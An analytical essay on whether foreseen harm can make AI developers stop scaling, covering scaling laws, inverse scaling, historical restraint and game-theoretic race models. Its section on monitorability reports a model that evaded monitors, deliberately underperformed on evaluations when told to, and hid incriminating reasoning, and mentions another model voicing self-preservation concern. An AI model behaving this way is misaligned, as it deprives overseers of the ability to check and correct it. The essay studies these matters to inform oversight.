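# Can foreseen harm lead AI developers to limit scaling?

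## What it means for scale to become counterproductive

Scaling means improving artificial intelligence (AI) models by using more computing power, more data or longer training. The models behind today's chatbots and coding agents consist of billions of numbers called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts these weights to make the model better at a task, at first predicting the next word in an enormous body of text and later solving problems or following instructions. Each adjustment takes computation, so a developer with more chips can train a larger model on more data for longer. Researchers have found that performance tends to improve with these inputs in a fairly regular way, and they call these patterns scaling laws. Only a few companies can pay for the largest training runs, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States and DeepSeek in China. A frontier model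 is one at or near the highest capability reached so far.

The people who run AI companies expect large gains from the next, bigger model, and some also expect it to be dangerous. Whether those who expect both will hold back, alone or together with rivals, depends a good deal on the kind of harm they foresee, because "too much scale" can mean three different things.

### Three claims about too much scale

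Suppose a developer is considering one more step of scaling, such as a training run ten times the size of the last. The developer would gain *g* from it, spend *c* on it, and damage its own aims by *d*. Everyone else would receive a benefit *b* and bear a harm *h*. All five are expected values, so a small chance of a very large loss counts.

In the mildest case, *g* is smaller than *c*. The model improves, but the improvement is worth less than the chips, electricity and staff cost. Nobody need be harmed, though the developer has overpaid. Saving money is reason enough to stop, and the developer needs no agreement with anyone, because a rival with the same figures would waste its own money by continuing. The stop lasts until chips get cheaper or someone finds a better training method.

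A more serious claim is that the step would be worthwhile on its own but damages something else the developer wants, so that *g* exceeds *c* but is less than *c + d*. The model might lose monitorability, meaning that the developer can no longer tell what it is doing and why. The developer might also fail to stop thieves from copying the weights or to keep the model within its instructions. A company can worry about all of this purely out of self-interest, because it wants to sell a product that works and keep control of its own computers. These worries give it more reason to wait than to give up, since *d* shrinks once the missing safeguard exists.

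A developer can also gain from a run that makes other people worse off by a larger amount. In that case *g* exceeds *c + d*, but *g + b* is less than *c + d + h*. As a hypothetical example, a run costs the developer $5 billion, earns it $8 billion and exposes it to $1 billion in expected damage. Outsiders gain $4 billion and bear an expected harm of $10 billion. The developer is $2 billion better off, but the developer and outsiders together are $4 billion worse off. Nothing in the developer's accounts gives it a reason to stop, so the reason has to come from conscience, law, liability or pressure from staff and the public.

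These categories overlap in practice. A disaster large enough to affect all of society would probably hurt the developer too, though the developer's share of the loss may be small. A company that announces a delay on safety grounds may also have run short of chips or found the new model disappointing. If it would have stopped anyway to save money, the delay is not evidence that foreseen harm restrains developers.

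### Illich's two thresholds

In *Tools for Conviviality* (1973), Ivan Illich, a critic of modern institutions, argued that a useful enterprise can grow until it defeats its own purpose. He described two "watersheds". After the first, the enterprise starts to help, and after the second, it starts to undo its own work. His main example was medicine. He placed its first watershed around 1913, when a patient with a standard disease began to have a better than even chance of getting an effective treatment from a medical graduate. He placed the second in the mid-1950s, by which time drug-resistant microbes and genetic damage from prenatal X-rays had made it plain that medicine was creating new kinds of disease. He did not insist on the exact years. He thought transport had gone the same way, with vehicles creating more distance than they helped people to bridge and society spending more time on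 traffic than it saved.

Illich distinguished declining returns from damage. He thought medicine approached the second watershed when additional professional care brought diminishing benefit, and passed it only when further growth meant more suffering for more people. He also expected an overgrown enterprise to frustrate the purpose people designed it for before it became a threat to society. If AI followed that order, developers would get an early warning, because their models would work badly for them before hurting anyone else. But AI may not follow it, since a model that does exactly what a paying fraudster asks works well for the customer and the developer while harming the victim.

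The Canadian broadcaster David Cayley, a friend of Illich, explains in *Ivan Illich as I Knew Him* that Illich's term "counter-productivity" had two meanings. One was that institutions grow so big that they obstruct their own work. The other was that professionals and their products take over basic human acts such as learning, healing and mourning. An institution can do this second kind of harm even while it flourishes.

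The usual objection is that Illich gave no test for when the second watershed has passed. In *Tools for Conviviality* he conceded that society has no quantitative standards for totaling harms like loneliness, prolonged suffering and social control. Cayley, in *Illich as Revolutionary*, agrees that Illich never tried to say exactly where the right balance lies, only that people can perceive it once they accept balance as the goal. Without a test, the claim is hard to check. Life expectancy in rich countries kept rising long after 1955, for example, but a defender can always answer that the damage no longer shows up in conventional measures.

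The objection goes a little too far. In *Energy and Equity* (1973), an essay on power use and traffic, Illich called the threshold definite and identifiable, and he put it at 15 miles per hour for traffic. Once some public vehicle went faster than that, he claimed, time grew scarcer and equality declined. To set a limit, he wrote, people must first accept that one is necessary. Research then has to find the range in which the critical value lies, and each community decides how much inequity and harrying it will tolerate in exchange for powerful machines. Analysis can therefore locate the harm, but setting the limit is a political decision. The evidence for his figure was thin by his own account, since he noted how little research existed on how vehicles affect people's time. The figure also marks where a harm begins, which doesn't show where the harm outweighs the benefit.

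It is also hard to say what counts as a tool. Illich's definition included syringes, factories, school curricula and whole systems for producing "decisions". The philosopher Carl Mitcham, in a study also titled *Tools for Conviviality* (2023), replies that physical devices and social institutions become harmful in distinct ways and need different kinds of analysis. AI has the same ambiguity, because a model can exceed what its developer can monitor and a company can outgrow a government's ability to restrain it. A limit on the size of training runs might address the first problem but do little about the second.

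### Restraint and foresight

Restraint is choosing not to take a step one could take. AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas uses the word more narrowly in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), for a decision to refrain indefinitely from developing a technology, or at least from deploying it. The wider meaning suits AI companies better because much of the restraint they practice or promise is temporary.

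A developer can delay a planned step, pause training until some condition holds, finish a model but withhold its release, or accept a limit with no end date. These measures differ in what they prevent. A withheld model remains on the company's computers, where staff can use it and thieves can try to steal it. A pause in training avoids that but leaves earlier models in service. Companies sometimes announce restraint in advance as a conditional commitment, such as "if the model can do X and safeguard Y is missing, we stop". Here X is a capability threshold, which is probably the closest thing the industry has to Illich's speed limit.

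Holding a product off the market can also slow the technology behind it. Rick Korzekwa describes how this happened to nuclear power in *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a 2023 summary of case studies from AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. At first, each doubling of total nuclear capacity cut the cost per kilowatt by a constant fraction. From around 1970, regulation and public opposition limited the number of new plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply and safely. Korzekwa is very uncertain whether AI would follow this pattern, since developers may be able to advance dangerous systems with little deployment.

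Foresight is a belief about harm that someone holds before the harm occurs. A company that halts a project after its system has broken into somebody's network is reacting to an incident. The distinction can blur, because a small accident can persuade people that a large one is coming. Opponents of nuclear power still cite the Fukushima disaster, and opponents of human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine or drug, cite the Tuskegee syphilis study. Korzekwa could not determine how much such events changed the course of these technologies and how much they simply gave opponents a memorable example. For a historical case, dates are the best check available. A memo or a vote from before the damage is good evidence of foresight, much stronger than a recollection from afterwards.

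### From foresight to stopping

For foreseen harm to stop a developer by the developer's own choice, five conditions have to hold together:

1. Somebody foresees the harm, clearly enough to say which step would bring it on.
2. The people who make the decision believe it. A warning from a junior researcher or an outside scientist has no effect if it convinces nobody with authority.
3. The harm costs those people something, whether in money, reputation, legal exposure, personal safety or conscience.
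4. Stopping would avoid it. If models already in use are enough to do the damage, a halt comes too late.
5. A rival would not simply cause the same harm instead.

How demanding restraint is depends on who is harmed. When scale damages the developer's own aims, the developer already has a reason to limit it, and a reckless rival mostly harms itself. When outsiders bear the harm, the developer may lose nothing by continuing, and stopping may not prevent the harm. Maas reports a common fear among sceptics of restraint that persuading some developers to delay would only let less scrupulous ones take the lead. Korzekwa has a related worry about partial success. For someone afraid of nuclear waste, two power plants are about twice as bad as one, so stopping half of them achieves half the aim. But a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world, in which case restraint by nearly every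 developer would still not be enough.

Outside institutions can sometimes provide the missing incentive to avoid harm. Korzekwa points out that regulators are blamed when something they approved goes wrong, but get little credit when it goes well and aren't held accountable for rejecting something beneficial. They therefore tend to refuse approval, even when this costs society billions of dollars. Requiring their approval gives the decision to people with a personal stake in avoiding harm, which the company's managers may lack. But because the restraint then comes from the regulator's foresight, such cases provide little evidence of what developers would do on their own.

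### Choosing cases from an incomplete record

Two surveys have gathered examples of people passing up a technology. Maas has described a longlist of about 160 possible cases, many of which he thought needed much more study. The examples in his Verfassungsblog essay include radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft, a 10-gigaton bomb that the physicist Edward Teller planned but nobody built, and most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered.

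The other survey, AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, has a tighter definition. It looks for cases where an actor could have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but declined because of downsides that would not directly affect that actor. This closely matches the situation of a developer that profits while others bear the harm. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists only three cases that the group has investigated: geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate), nuclear power and challenge trials for vaccines. It lists chlorofluorocarbons, a class of industrial chemicals, and various weapons as merely plausible cases.

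Even the three investigated cases are open to doubt. By Korzekwa's figures, geoengineering could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for a thousandth of that amount, but whoever paid for it would not receive those benefits as revenue. Having covid vaccines two months sooner would have saved many lives, but it is unclear that Pfizer or Moderna would have earned much more. Korzekwa regards this gap between public benefit and private profit as the biggest reason to doubt that his cases show strong resistance to temptation. AI companies, by contrast, can earn revenue by selling what they build.

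Estimates of how often people hold back a technology can be too low or too high. A technology dropped at an early stage leaves few documents, while people remember dangerous weapons and failed arms treaties. Maas concludes that people underestimate how often restraint occurs. He adds that observers who do see it tend to misread it, assuming that the technology could never have worked and that its backers would otherwise have pursued it at full speed. But researchers looking for restraint can also overcount it by including projects that ended because they were unprofitable. Maas's list of delayed technologies includes electric cars, which it says lost out after 1900 because buyers thought petrol cars more masculine, but the poor range of early batteries explains this at least as well. He accepts that some backers gave up because a project looked unworkable, too expensive or redundant, and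 others because of infighting or political instability. Treaties, reputation, public pressure and genuine concern about risk appear to explain only a few cases.

Such lists also can't provide a success rate, because they leave out the technologies that people built despite a warning. A fairer comparison starts with the warning and traces what happened next. Biologists who feared their own experiments, physicists who advised against the hydrogen bomb, and chemical and oil companies whose products threatened the atmosphere all left records from before the worst of the harm, and only some of them stopped. Cases like these can show which condition held or failed, but not how often restraint works in general. Applying them to AI also takes some care. Maas notes that developers have found it easier to give up technologies that had a long and uncertain path to any payoff, no profitable uses along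 the way, and a single institution in charge. An AI company can sell each model while it trains the next, and it has several competitors doing the same.

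## Can developers see the harmful point coming?

A developer who wants to stop before scale becomes harmful has to know something about the next model before training it. Researchers can forecast well how accurately a larger model will predict text, but they are much worse at forecasting what it will be able to do or how it will behave.

### What a scaling law predicts

A language model in training reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that probability was one half, the loss is 0.69, and if it was one in a hundred, the loss is 4.6. The average loss over a large sample of text falls in a regular way as training grows:

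*L(C) = E + aC^(−b)*

*C* is the amount of computation used in training, and *L(C)* is the resulting loss. *E* is the loss that would remain however large *C* became. *Fast and Simplex* (2025) describes it as the entropy of natural text, the unpredictability that no model can remove because a sentence can continue in more than one way. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) calls *E* the irreducible loss and the second term, *aC^(−b)*, the reducible loss. The constant *a* scales the reducible loss, and the exponent *b* sets how fast it shrinks as *C* grows.

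The exponent *b* is small. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gave an early and influential estimate of about 0.054, using a version of the formula without *E*. If *b* is 0.05, ten times as much computation multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of about 11%. A hundredfold increase in computation cuts it by about 21%, and halving it takes roughly a millionfold increase.

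Researchers often report perplexity, *e^L*, instead of the loss *L*. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, of which 1.7 is irreducible. Its perplexity is about 7.39, roughly the uncertainty of an even choice among seven tokens. Ten times the computation would lower the loss to 1.97 and the perplexity to 7.15.

The scaling law is based on observation, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats it as a local fit because the slope differs between experimental setups. The law can also be hard to find. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million weights and checked them on models of up to 268 million. At each size, they tried different combinations of training settings, such as how large each adjustment to the weights should be. They could see no law with only 4 combinations, but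 got an accurate one with 256. Even then, they warn, extrapolating the loss to larger models compounds small errors.

### From loss to abilities

Scaling laws describe a model's perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts the next word, and low perplexity is not harmful in itself. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology argued in 2024 that people misread these laws, because users care about new abilities, which follow no comparable regularity. Researchers call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) explains that such abilities are hard to predict because performance looks the same at all the smaller scales. A developer who tests a series of small models and sees only failures can't tell how much larger a model must be to succeed.

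Some of this suddenness may come from how researchers score models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts an argument by Schaeffer and others that emergent abilities can disappear when researchers replace an all-or-nothing score with a smooth one. If an answer requires ten correct tokens in a row, a model that gets each token right 80% of the time produces the whole answer 11% of the time. At 90% per token the figure is 35%, and at 99% it is 90%. The underlying skill improves gradually while the score jumps, so a developer who tracked the skill would have seen the jump coming.

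This answer works well for tasks that someone has already thought of and can score token by token, but it helps less with harm. A program for breaking into a computer network does little damage when it is nine-tenths correct and a great deal once it works, so the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) also report in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* that changing the score doesn't always remove the jump.

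Those three researchers re-examined an earlier study of 46 common tests and found that performance rose smoothly as loss fell on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the other 28, performance got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, or followed no clear trend. On one reading-comprehension test, which of two collections of training text came out better depended on whether the researchers measured perplexity on web pages or on program code. Scores on a test of common sense tracked loss erratically in one research group's setup and cleanly in another's. The 39% covers ordinary tests, and dangerous abilities could be easier or harder to forecast. The three researchers also acknowledge that better methods may fix much of the problem, as happened with training neural networks in general.

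Lourie and colleagues (2026) build on a more hopeful finding, that two models trained on the same data have about the same abilities if they have the same perplexity, whatever their size or design. A developer could therefore infer a new model's abilities from those of an existing model with the same perplexity. But this works only for perplexities that some model has already reached, and developers at the frontier need to know what happens at lower ones.

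Perplexity also misses the effects of post-training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and solve problems after it has learned to predict text in pretraining. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites studies in which post-training brought out latent abilities, so that models built with similar amounts of computation differed widely in what they could do. Any training limit based on perplexity would have to deal with both problems.

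### When larger models did worse

Greater scale has sometimes made models worse at a task, a pattern that researchers call inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports on a public contest to find examples. Entrants submitted sets of questions, and the organisers ran them on several families of models trained with about 10^18 to 10^23 FLOPs (elementary arithmetic operations). They also used private models that entrants couldn't see, so that nobody could win by exploiting the quirks of one family. Of 99 submissions, 11 won third prizes, and none met the criteria for a higher prize.

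The winning tasks were mostly easy for people. In one, the model had to repeat a sentence exactly, including a spelling mistake, and larger models were more likely to correct the mistake. In another, the prompt redefined a familiar symbol, such as setting π to 462, and the model had to answer a question using the new value. The organisers attributed these failures to larger models relying more on what they learned in pretraining and less on the prompt. They attributed other failures to bad patterns in the training text, misleading examples in the prompt, and easier tasks that resembled the real one.

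Many of these trends soon reversed in a larger model. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which came out before the organisers' own paper, tested the 11 tasks on Google's PaLM. PaLM was trained with about five times as much computation as the largest model in the contest. Performance still got steadily worse with size on only four tasks. On six it fell and then recovered, making a U shape, and on one it improved throughout. Adding one worked example to the prompt made the trends on the remaining four tasks U-shaped or flat.

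Wei and colleagues offer a speculative explanation, which can be illustrated by a contest task that inserts the word "not" into ordinary questions. On this account, a small model answers at random. A medium-sized model can answer the original question, so it gives that answer, which is now wrong. A large enough model takes the "not" into account. If this is right, a developer who stopped scaling when performance fell in the middle range would have stopped too early. But even where performance recovered, the largest PaLM model still did no better than the smallest on several tasks. One contest task also went the opposite way, with performance improving at first and then getting worse.

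Recent work suggests that inverse scaling persists on a minority of problems. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) compared models of up to 10 billion weights with models of at least 70 billion on 1,485 problems. The small models did consistently better on 115 of them, or 7.7%, averaging 66.1% correct against 41.5%. The gap is so large partly because the researchers selected those 115 problems for showing it. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) examined 375 cases in which a smaller model had beaten a larger one, all involving models that accept images as well as text. Asking both models to reason step by step reversed the result in 101 cases, but the smaller model kept a clear lead in 96. The study covers only models with published weights, because companies don't disclose the size of their proprietary ones, so it provides little evidence about the most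 advanced models.

Developers now also scale the computation a model uses when it answers, mainly by letting it reason for longer. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) set out to build tasks on which longer reasoning would lower accuracy. In one, they told the model that it had an apple and an orange, added some irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asked how many fruits it had. The answer was always two. As Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%. When the irrelevant material was computer code, it fell to about 80%.

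The largest drop in the study is harder to interpret. With five distracting statements, the accuracy of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, fell from 70% to 30%. This happened when the researchers let R1 choose how long to reason and then ranked its answers by length, but not when they asked it directly to reason longer. R1 may have written more on questions it was already likely to get wrong. Claude Opus 4 got worse under both procedures, which is better evidence that the extra reasoning lowered accuracy. On standard arithmetic tests, the models stayed accurate however long they reasoned.

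Gema and colleagues also found that another model, Claude Sonnet 4, expressed more concern for self-preservation when it reasoned for longer. This is closer to the harms people fear from AI than miscounting fruit is, but the finding is about the model's written answers to test questions, not its actions.

Better training can remove some of these effects. In *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025), longer reasoning made an untrained audio model collapse and gave no clear benefit to one with standard training. After the researchers rewarded the quality of the reasoning, accuracy rose with length to a peak of 76.5%. Adding a penalty for needless reasoning raised the peak to 77.1%, at only 35 to 40 tokens. Accuracy still peaked at a particular length, but that length depended on the training.

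In almost all of these studies, the harm is a wrong answer. Developers can find wrong answers by testing, customers will complain about them, and another round of training may fix them. Inverse scaling shows that larger models aren't always better, but it gives little reason to stop scaling altogether.

### Losing sight of a model's reasoning

A loss of monitorability is more serious, because it weakens the tests themselves. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A developer can have people or other software read this text for signs that the model is cheating or planning something it shouldn't. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* explains that this can work far better than watching only what a model does. It also says researchers worry that changes in training, in data or even continued scaling could destroy this advantage.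 The Next Web (2026) reported that a July 2025 position paper by about forty researchers, including some from OpenAI and Google, called this kind of monitoring new and fragile.

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable broadly available model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being caught, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid reasoning inside innocent-looking text. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card, a technical report on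 the model, as describing a "substantial decrease" in monitorability across most output lengths.

In mitigation, OpenAI said that the findings came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade its monitors, and that Astra otherwise seemed to behave better than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol did. But a model whose reasoning is harder to read could also draw fewer flags because the monitors miss more. An update to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), made six days after the release, concedes part of this. It says that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability, and that readers should weigh it alongside the limits of monitoring and signs that the model knew when it was being tested.

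It isn't clear that scale caused the decline. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, a design that passes information through the same layers repeatedly before producing a token, so more of the work can happen without appearing as text. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher quoted in Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026), thought Astra could solve hard competition mathematics "entirely in its head". OpenAI has not confirmed reports that it knowingly gave up some visibility to gain capability. If the design was responsible, a developer could build an equally large model that was easier to monitor. But according to Fortune, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group, replied to OpenAI's chief scientist that others might take such designs further even if OpenAI doesn't.

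Astra is a mixed case of foresight. Researchers, including some at OpenAI, saw the general danger more than a year earlier. OpenAI learned how much the new model had changed by testing it, after paying to build it. The company then released it with additional monitoring, a few weeks after its agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

### Has scale already gone too far?

Some critics would say that developers have already passed the harmful point. *Limits to AI Growth* (Bhardwaj, Alexander and Becker, 2025) summarises an argument that matches researchers Gaël Varoquaux, Sasha Luccioni and Meredith Whittaker's critique of the "bigger-is-better" paradigm. According to this argument, the pursuit of size is environmentally unsustainable, lowers the quality of training data, and concentrates power in ways that damage innovation and society. The proposed remedy is to judge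 progress by how efficiently a system uses resources and to be open about size and cost.

Bhardwaj and colleagues report that Google's emissions rose by nearly 50% between 2019 and 2023, and Meta's by 66% between 2021 and 2023. Water consumption at Google's data centres rose from 16 billion litres in 2021 to 28 billion in 2023. They also cite an estimate that air pollution from data centres will cause 1,300 deaths a year in the United States by 2030. People outside the companies bear these harms, and a developer can keep profiting while the harms grow.

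The figures show harm, but showing net harm would require totalling the benefits as well. Company-wide emissions also include much that is unrelated to AI. And for widely used models, as Bhardwaj and colleagues point out, answering users' questions takes far more energy than training does. A cap on training runs would reduce that consumption only to the extent that smaller models need less energy per answer. The argument about concentration of power is more closely tied to scale, since each increase in the cost of a frontier model reduces the number of organisations that can build one. But concentration of power is also the hardest of these harms to measure, and Illich had the same difficulty with loneliness and social control.

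The opposite view is that benefits are still rising and nobody has shown a harmful point. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, notes that even shrinking improvements may continue to justify the expense. Some measures of safety have also improved along with capability. In one of the contest's tasks, performance eventually worsened with size on prompt injection, in which text that a model is reading contains instructions meant to hijack it. But in OpenAI's own test of such attacks, its models' success in resisting them rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra, cutting failures to about one eighteenth. Much of this improvement came from special training against these attacks, so it isn't a benefit of scale alone, but it shows that a larger model need not be more dangerous in every respect.

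This argument works well against the claim that models are getting worse across the board, but less well against the fear of rare disasters. A one in a thousand chance of an enormous loss could outweigh all the ordinary benefits without showing up in any average, and the first clear evidence of it might be the disaster itself. A developer that insists on proof will therefore end up reacting to an incident, whatever its intentions.

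A third possibility is that the harmful point isn't fixed, because the harm from a model depends on the safeguards around it. OpenAI encrypted the stored versions of Astra, set up monitoring that alerts staff who can halt the model's work, and suspended internal uses that didn't meet the new rules. The same model would presumably be more dangerous at a company that did none of this. OpenAI's chief scientist holds a version of this view. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) concludes that confidence in monitoring will increasingly set the pace of progress, more than capability will, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

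This seems the most plausible of the three views, since both the audio experiment and the work on prompt injection show that a harmful trend can respond to training. It also explains why AI companies prefer conditional commitments to a fixed limit on computation. But it depends on safeguards improving at least as fast as models do, and Astra is a counterexample, because the step that made it more capable also made a major safeguard less useful. Someone must also judge when the safeguards are good enough, and if that is the developer, it can always move the harmful point a little further away.

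### Holding back because it did not pay

AI companies have slowed one kind of scaling before, apparently without fearing harm. According to CSET, raising the computing budget for a model that writes programs from $10 million to $100 million increased the share of programs that worked from about 65% to about 75%. A billion-dollar model would reach only about 80%, and a trillion-dollar model 90%. Researchers had already beaten those scores by using existing models more cleverly. This is too much scale in the mildest sense, where the next step costs more than it returns.

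In late 2024, The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all run into problems with their next models. Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, in *Is AI progress slowing down?*, thought it credible that companies had completed larger training runs without releasing the results. They listed several possible reasons, including technical failures and models too underwhelming to sell. OpenAI released a large model, GPT-4.5, in February 2025, and many people found it disappointing. GPT-5 followed that summer. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, it used less pretraining computation than GPT-4.5, whereas each previous generation had used around a hundred times more than the one before.

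Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from autumn 2025, attributes the change to a shortage of chips and to reasoning training, which gave comparable improvements for a small fraction of the cost. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and that a pretraining run of 10^27 FLOPs would need at least 200,000 of them for months. OpenAI also needed chips to serve its customers and run experiments. xAI's Grok 4 had more pretraining than any other model at the time, yet reviewers didn't find it markedly better than smaller rivals.

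The companies gave up very little. They postponed one use of computation because another gave better returns, and they kept buying chips. Microsoft planned to invest $80 billion in AI data centres in 2025, and Google's parent company raised its spending plans to $85 billion. If scaling means using more computation in any stage of training, it never stopped. They didn't need a safety agreement to make this change, because each company faced a similar shortage and had found the same cheaper alternative.

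Cost can put a lasting stop to scaling. AI as Normal Technology gives the example of computer chipmakers, who stopped competing on processor clock speed in the 2000s once further increases became expensive and mostly pointless. Nothing in the earlier trend showed that it was about to end. Cost may not have the same lasting effect on pretraining, because the conditions that made large runs unattractive were already changing by late 2025. New data centres were opening, and the cost of further reasoning training was catching up with that of pretraining.

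The episode also gives reason to doubt insiders' foresight. Narayanan and colleagues point out that industry leaders had promised years of further scaling and then reversed themselves within weeks. They estimate that inside knowledge gives a lead of a few months at most, and note that executives have commercial reasons for what they predict. Executives have commercial reasons for warnings too, though these are less obvious. A chief scientist who says his company's product is hard to monitor gives customers a reason to hesitate, but he also tells them that the product is powerful.

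It is uncertain whether the slowdown in pretraining lasted into 2026. Epoch's researchers expected GPT-6 to use more pretraining computation than GPT-4.5, while You thought that nobody would complete a run of 10^27 FLOPs before 2027. OpenAI's description of Astra's training mentions varied data and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers, but gives no figure for computation.

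## When stopping pays: one developer, then two

A developer might scale too far because it forecasts harm poorly or because it has an incentive to keep scaling. Even if a self-interested developer knew exactly how likely the next scaling step was to cause harm, it could still do best by taking that step.

### One developer

A developer with no rivals stops scaling when its gain from the next step no longer covers its costs and the harm it would itself suffer. It ignores the effects on outsiders, so it stops too late whenever further steps would do outsiders more harm than good.

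The table gives an invented example. The developer's gain from each successive step shrinks, while the expected harm triples. The developer bears a tenth of the harm, and outsiders get no benefit.

| Step | Developer's gain after costs | Added harm to everyone | Developer's share of the harm | Net result for developer | Net result for everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12 | 1 | 0.1 | 11.9 | 11 |
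| 2 | 10 | 3 | 0.3 | 9.7 | 7 |
| 3 | 8 | 9 | 0.9 | 7.1 | −1 |
| 4 | 6 | 27 | 2.7 | 3.3 | −21 |
| 5 | 4 | 81 | 8.1 | −4.1 | −77 |

Society does best if the developer stops after step 2, but the developer stops after step 4. The two extra steps earn it 10.4 but leave society as a whole, including the developer, 22 worse off. Foreseen harm does restrain this developer, since it turns down a profitable fifth step, but a company that stops to protect itself may still stop too late for society.

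Making the developer pay for all the harm would move its stopping point back to step 2. This works poorly for very large disasters, because a company can't pay out more than it owns. A 1% chance of a $10 trillion loss is an expected harm of $100 billion. A company with $500 billion would expect to pay at most $5 billion of that, even if the law made it liable for everything. The developer may instead stop too early if outsiders gain more from a step than they lose, as they might from a cheap vaccine.

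### Two developers

A rival changes the calculation because a developer that stops can fall behind. Suppose two developers each decide whether to take the next step. If only one takes it, that developer earns 10 and the other loses 3. If both take it, competition cuts their earnings to 4 each. If either or both take it, a disaster costing each developer 100 follows with probability *q*. If both stop, each gets 0. These numbers are illustrative too, and the table shows one developer's expected result.

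| | Rival stops | Rival goes on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer stops | 0 | −3 − 100*q* |
| Developer goes on | 10 − 100*q* | 4 − 100*q* |

If the rival goes on, going on too leaves the developer 7 better off, whatever the value of *q*. The rival's step has already created the danger, so stopping only adds a commercial loss. If the rival stops, the developer is still better off going on as long as *q* is below 10%.

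When *q* is below 4%, both developers prefer racing to stopping together, because 4 − 100*q* is positive. They therefore have no reason to agree to stop, though outsiders may badly want them to.

Between 4% and 10%, the two developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by going on whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both stopped. At 6%, each expects to lose 2 if both go on and would get 0 if both stopped. But a developer that goes on while its rival stops expects to gain 4, so a promise alone gives neither a reason to stop.

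The same two developers may cooperate if they face this choice repeatedly and each can see what the other did. A developer that cheats gains 4 once, then loses 2 in every later round because its rival stops cooperating. Cheating therefore leaves it worse off if it expects more than two later rounds. This holds only if the rival detects the cheating and the cheater doesn't gain a lead so large that later rounds don't matter.

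When *q* is above 10%, the dilemma becomes an assurance game, in which each side prefers to stop if the other stops and to go on if the other goes on. At 12%, going on alone brings an expected loss of 2, so a developer that trusts its rival to stop will stop too. But a developer that stops while its rival goes on has an expected loss of 15, compared with 8 if both go on. Stopping is better only if the developer thinks its rival's chance of stopping is above 7/(100*q* − 3), which is 78% when *q* is 12%. For developers who recognize the danger, this threshold falls as the danger rises, to 41% when *q* is 20% and 15% when *q* is 50%.

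Fear of losing makes stopping less attractive. If the loss from being left behind were 50 instead of 3, as it might be for a state afraid of domination, a developer facing a 12% risk of disaster would need to be 96% confident that its rival would stop too.

This example depends heavily on the assumption that a second developer adds no danger of its own. That is reasonable if both use the same method and the method has a hidden flaw, but less reasonable for accidents and thefts, which can happen at each company separately. If each run carried its own independent risk *q*, a developer whose rival goes on would do better to stop once *q* passed about 7.6%. Above 10%, unless disaster was nearly certain, it would do best to stop whatever the rival did, so it would need no assurance that the rival would stop too. The common argument that a rival will do it anyway is therefore weaker for accidents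 and thefts than for a shared flaw.

### When developers disagree about the danger

So far both developers have agreed on *q*. Now suppose an optimistic developer believes *q* is 2% and a cautious one believes it is 12%. The optimist expects to gain 8 by going on alone and 2 in a race, so it goes on whatever the other does. The cautious developer can predict this. It expects to lose 8 by joining the race and 15 by staying out, so it joins, and it can do so while sincerely warning that the step is reckless.

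An agreement to stop wouldn't attract the optimist either, since it values the race at 2 and a joint stop at 0. In principle, the cautious developer could pay it to stop. By their own estimates, the cautious developer would gain 8 from a joint stop and the optimist would lose 2, so any payment between 2 and 8 would leave both better off. But such payments would reward rivals for pretending to be optimistic.

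The alternative is to persuade the optimistic developer that the risk is higher. If it raised its estimate from 2% to 5%, it would want a binding agreement but would still cheat on a voluntary one. It would keep a voluntary agreement only if it put the risk above 10% and trusted the other developer to do the same. In this example, then, neither developer stops unless both foresee the harm and each knows that the other does. If both put the risk at 12% but each thought the other put it at 2%, both would keep scaling.

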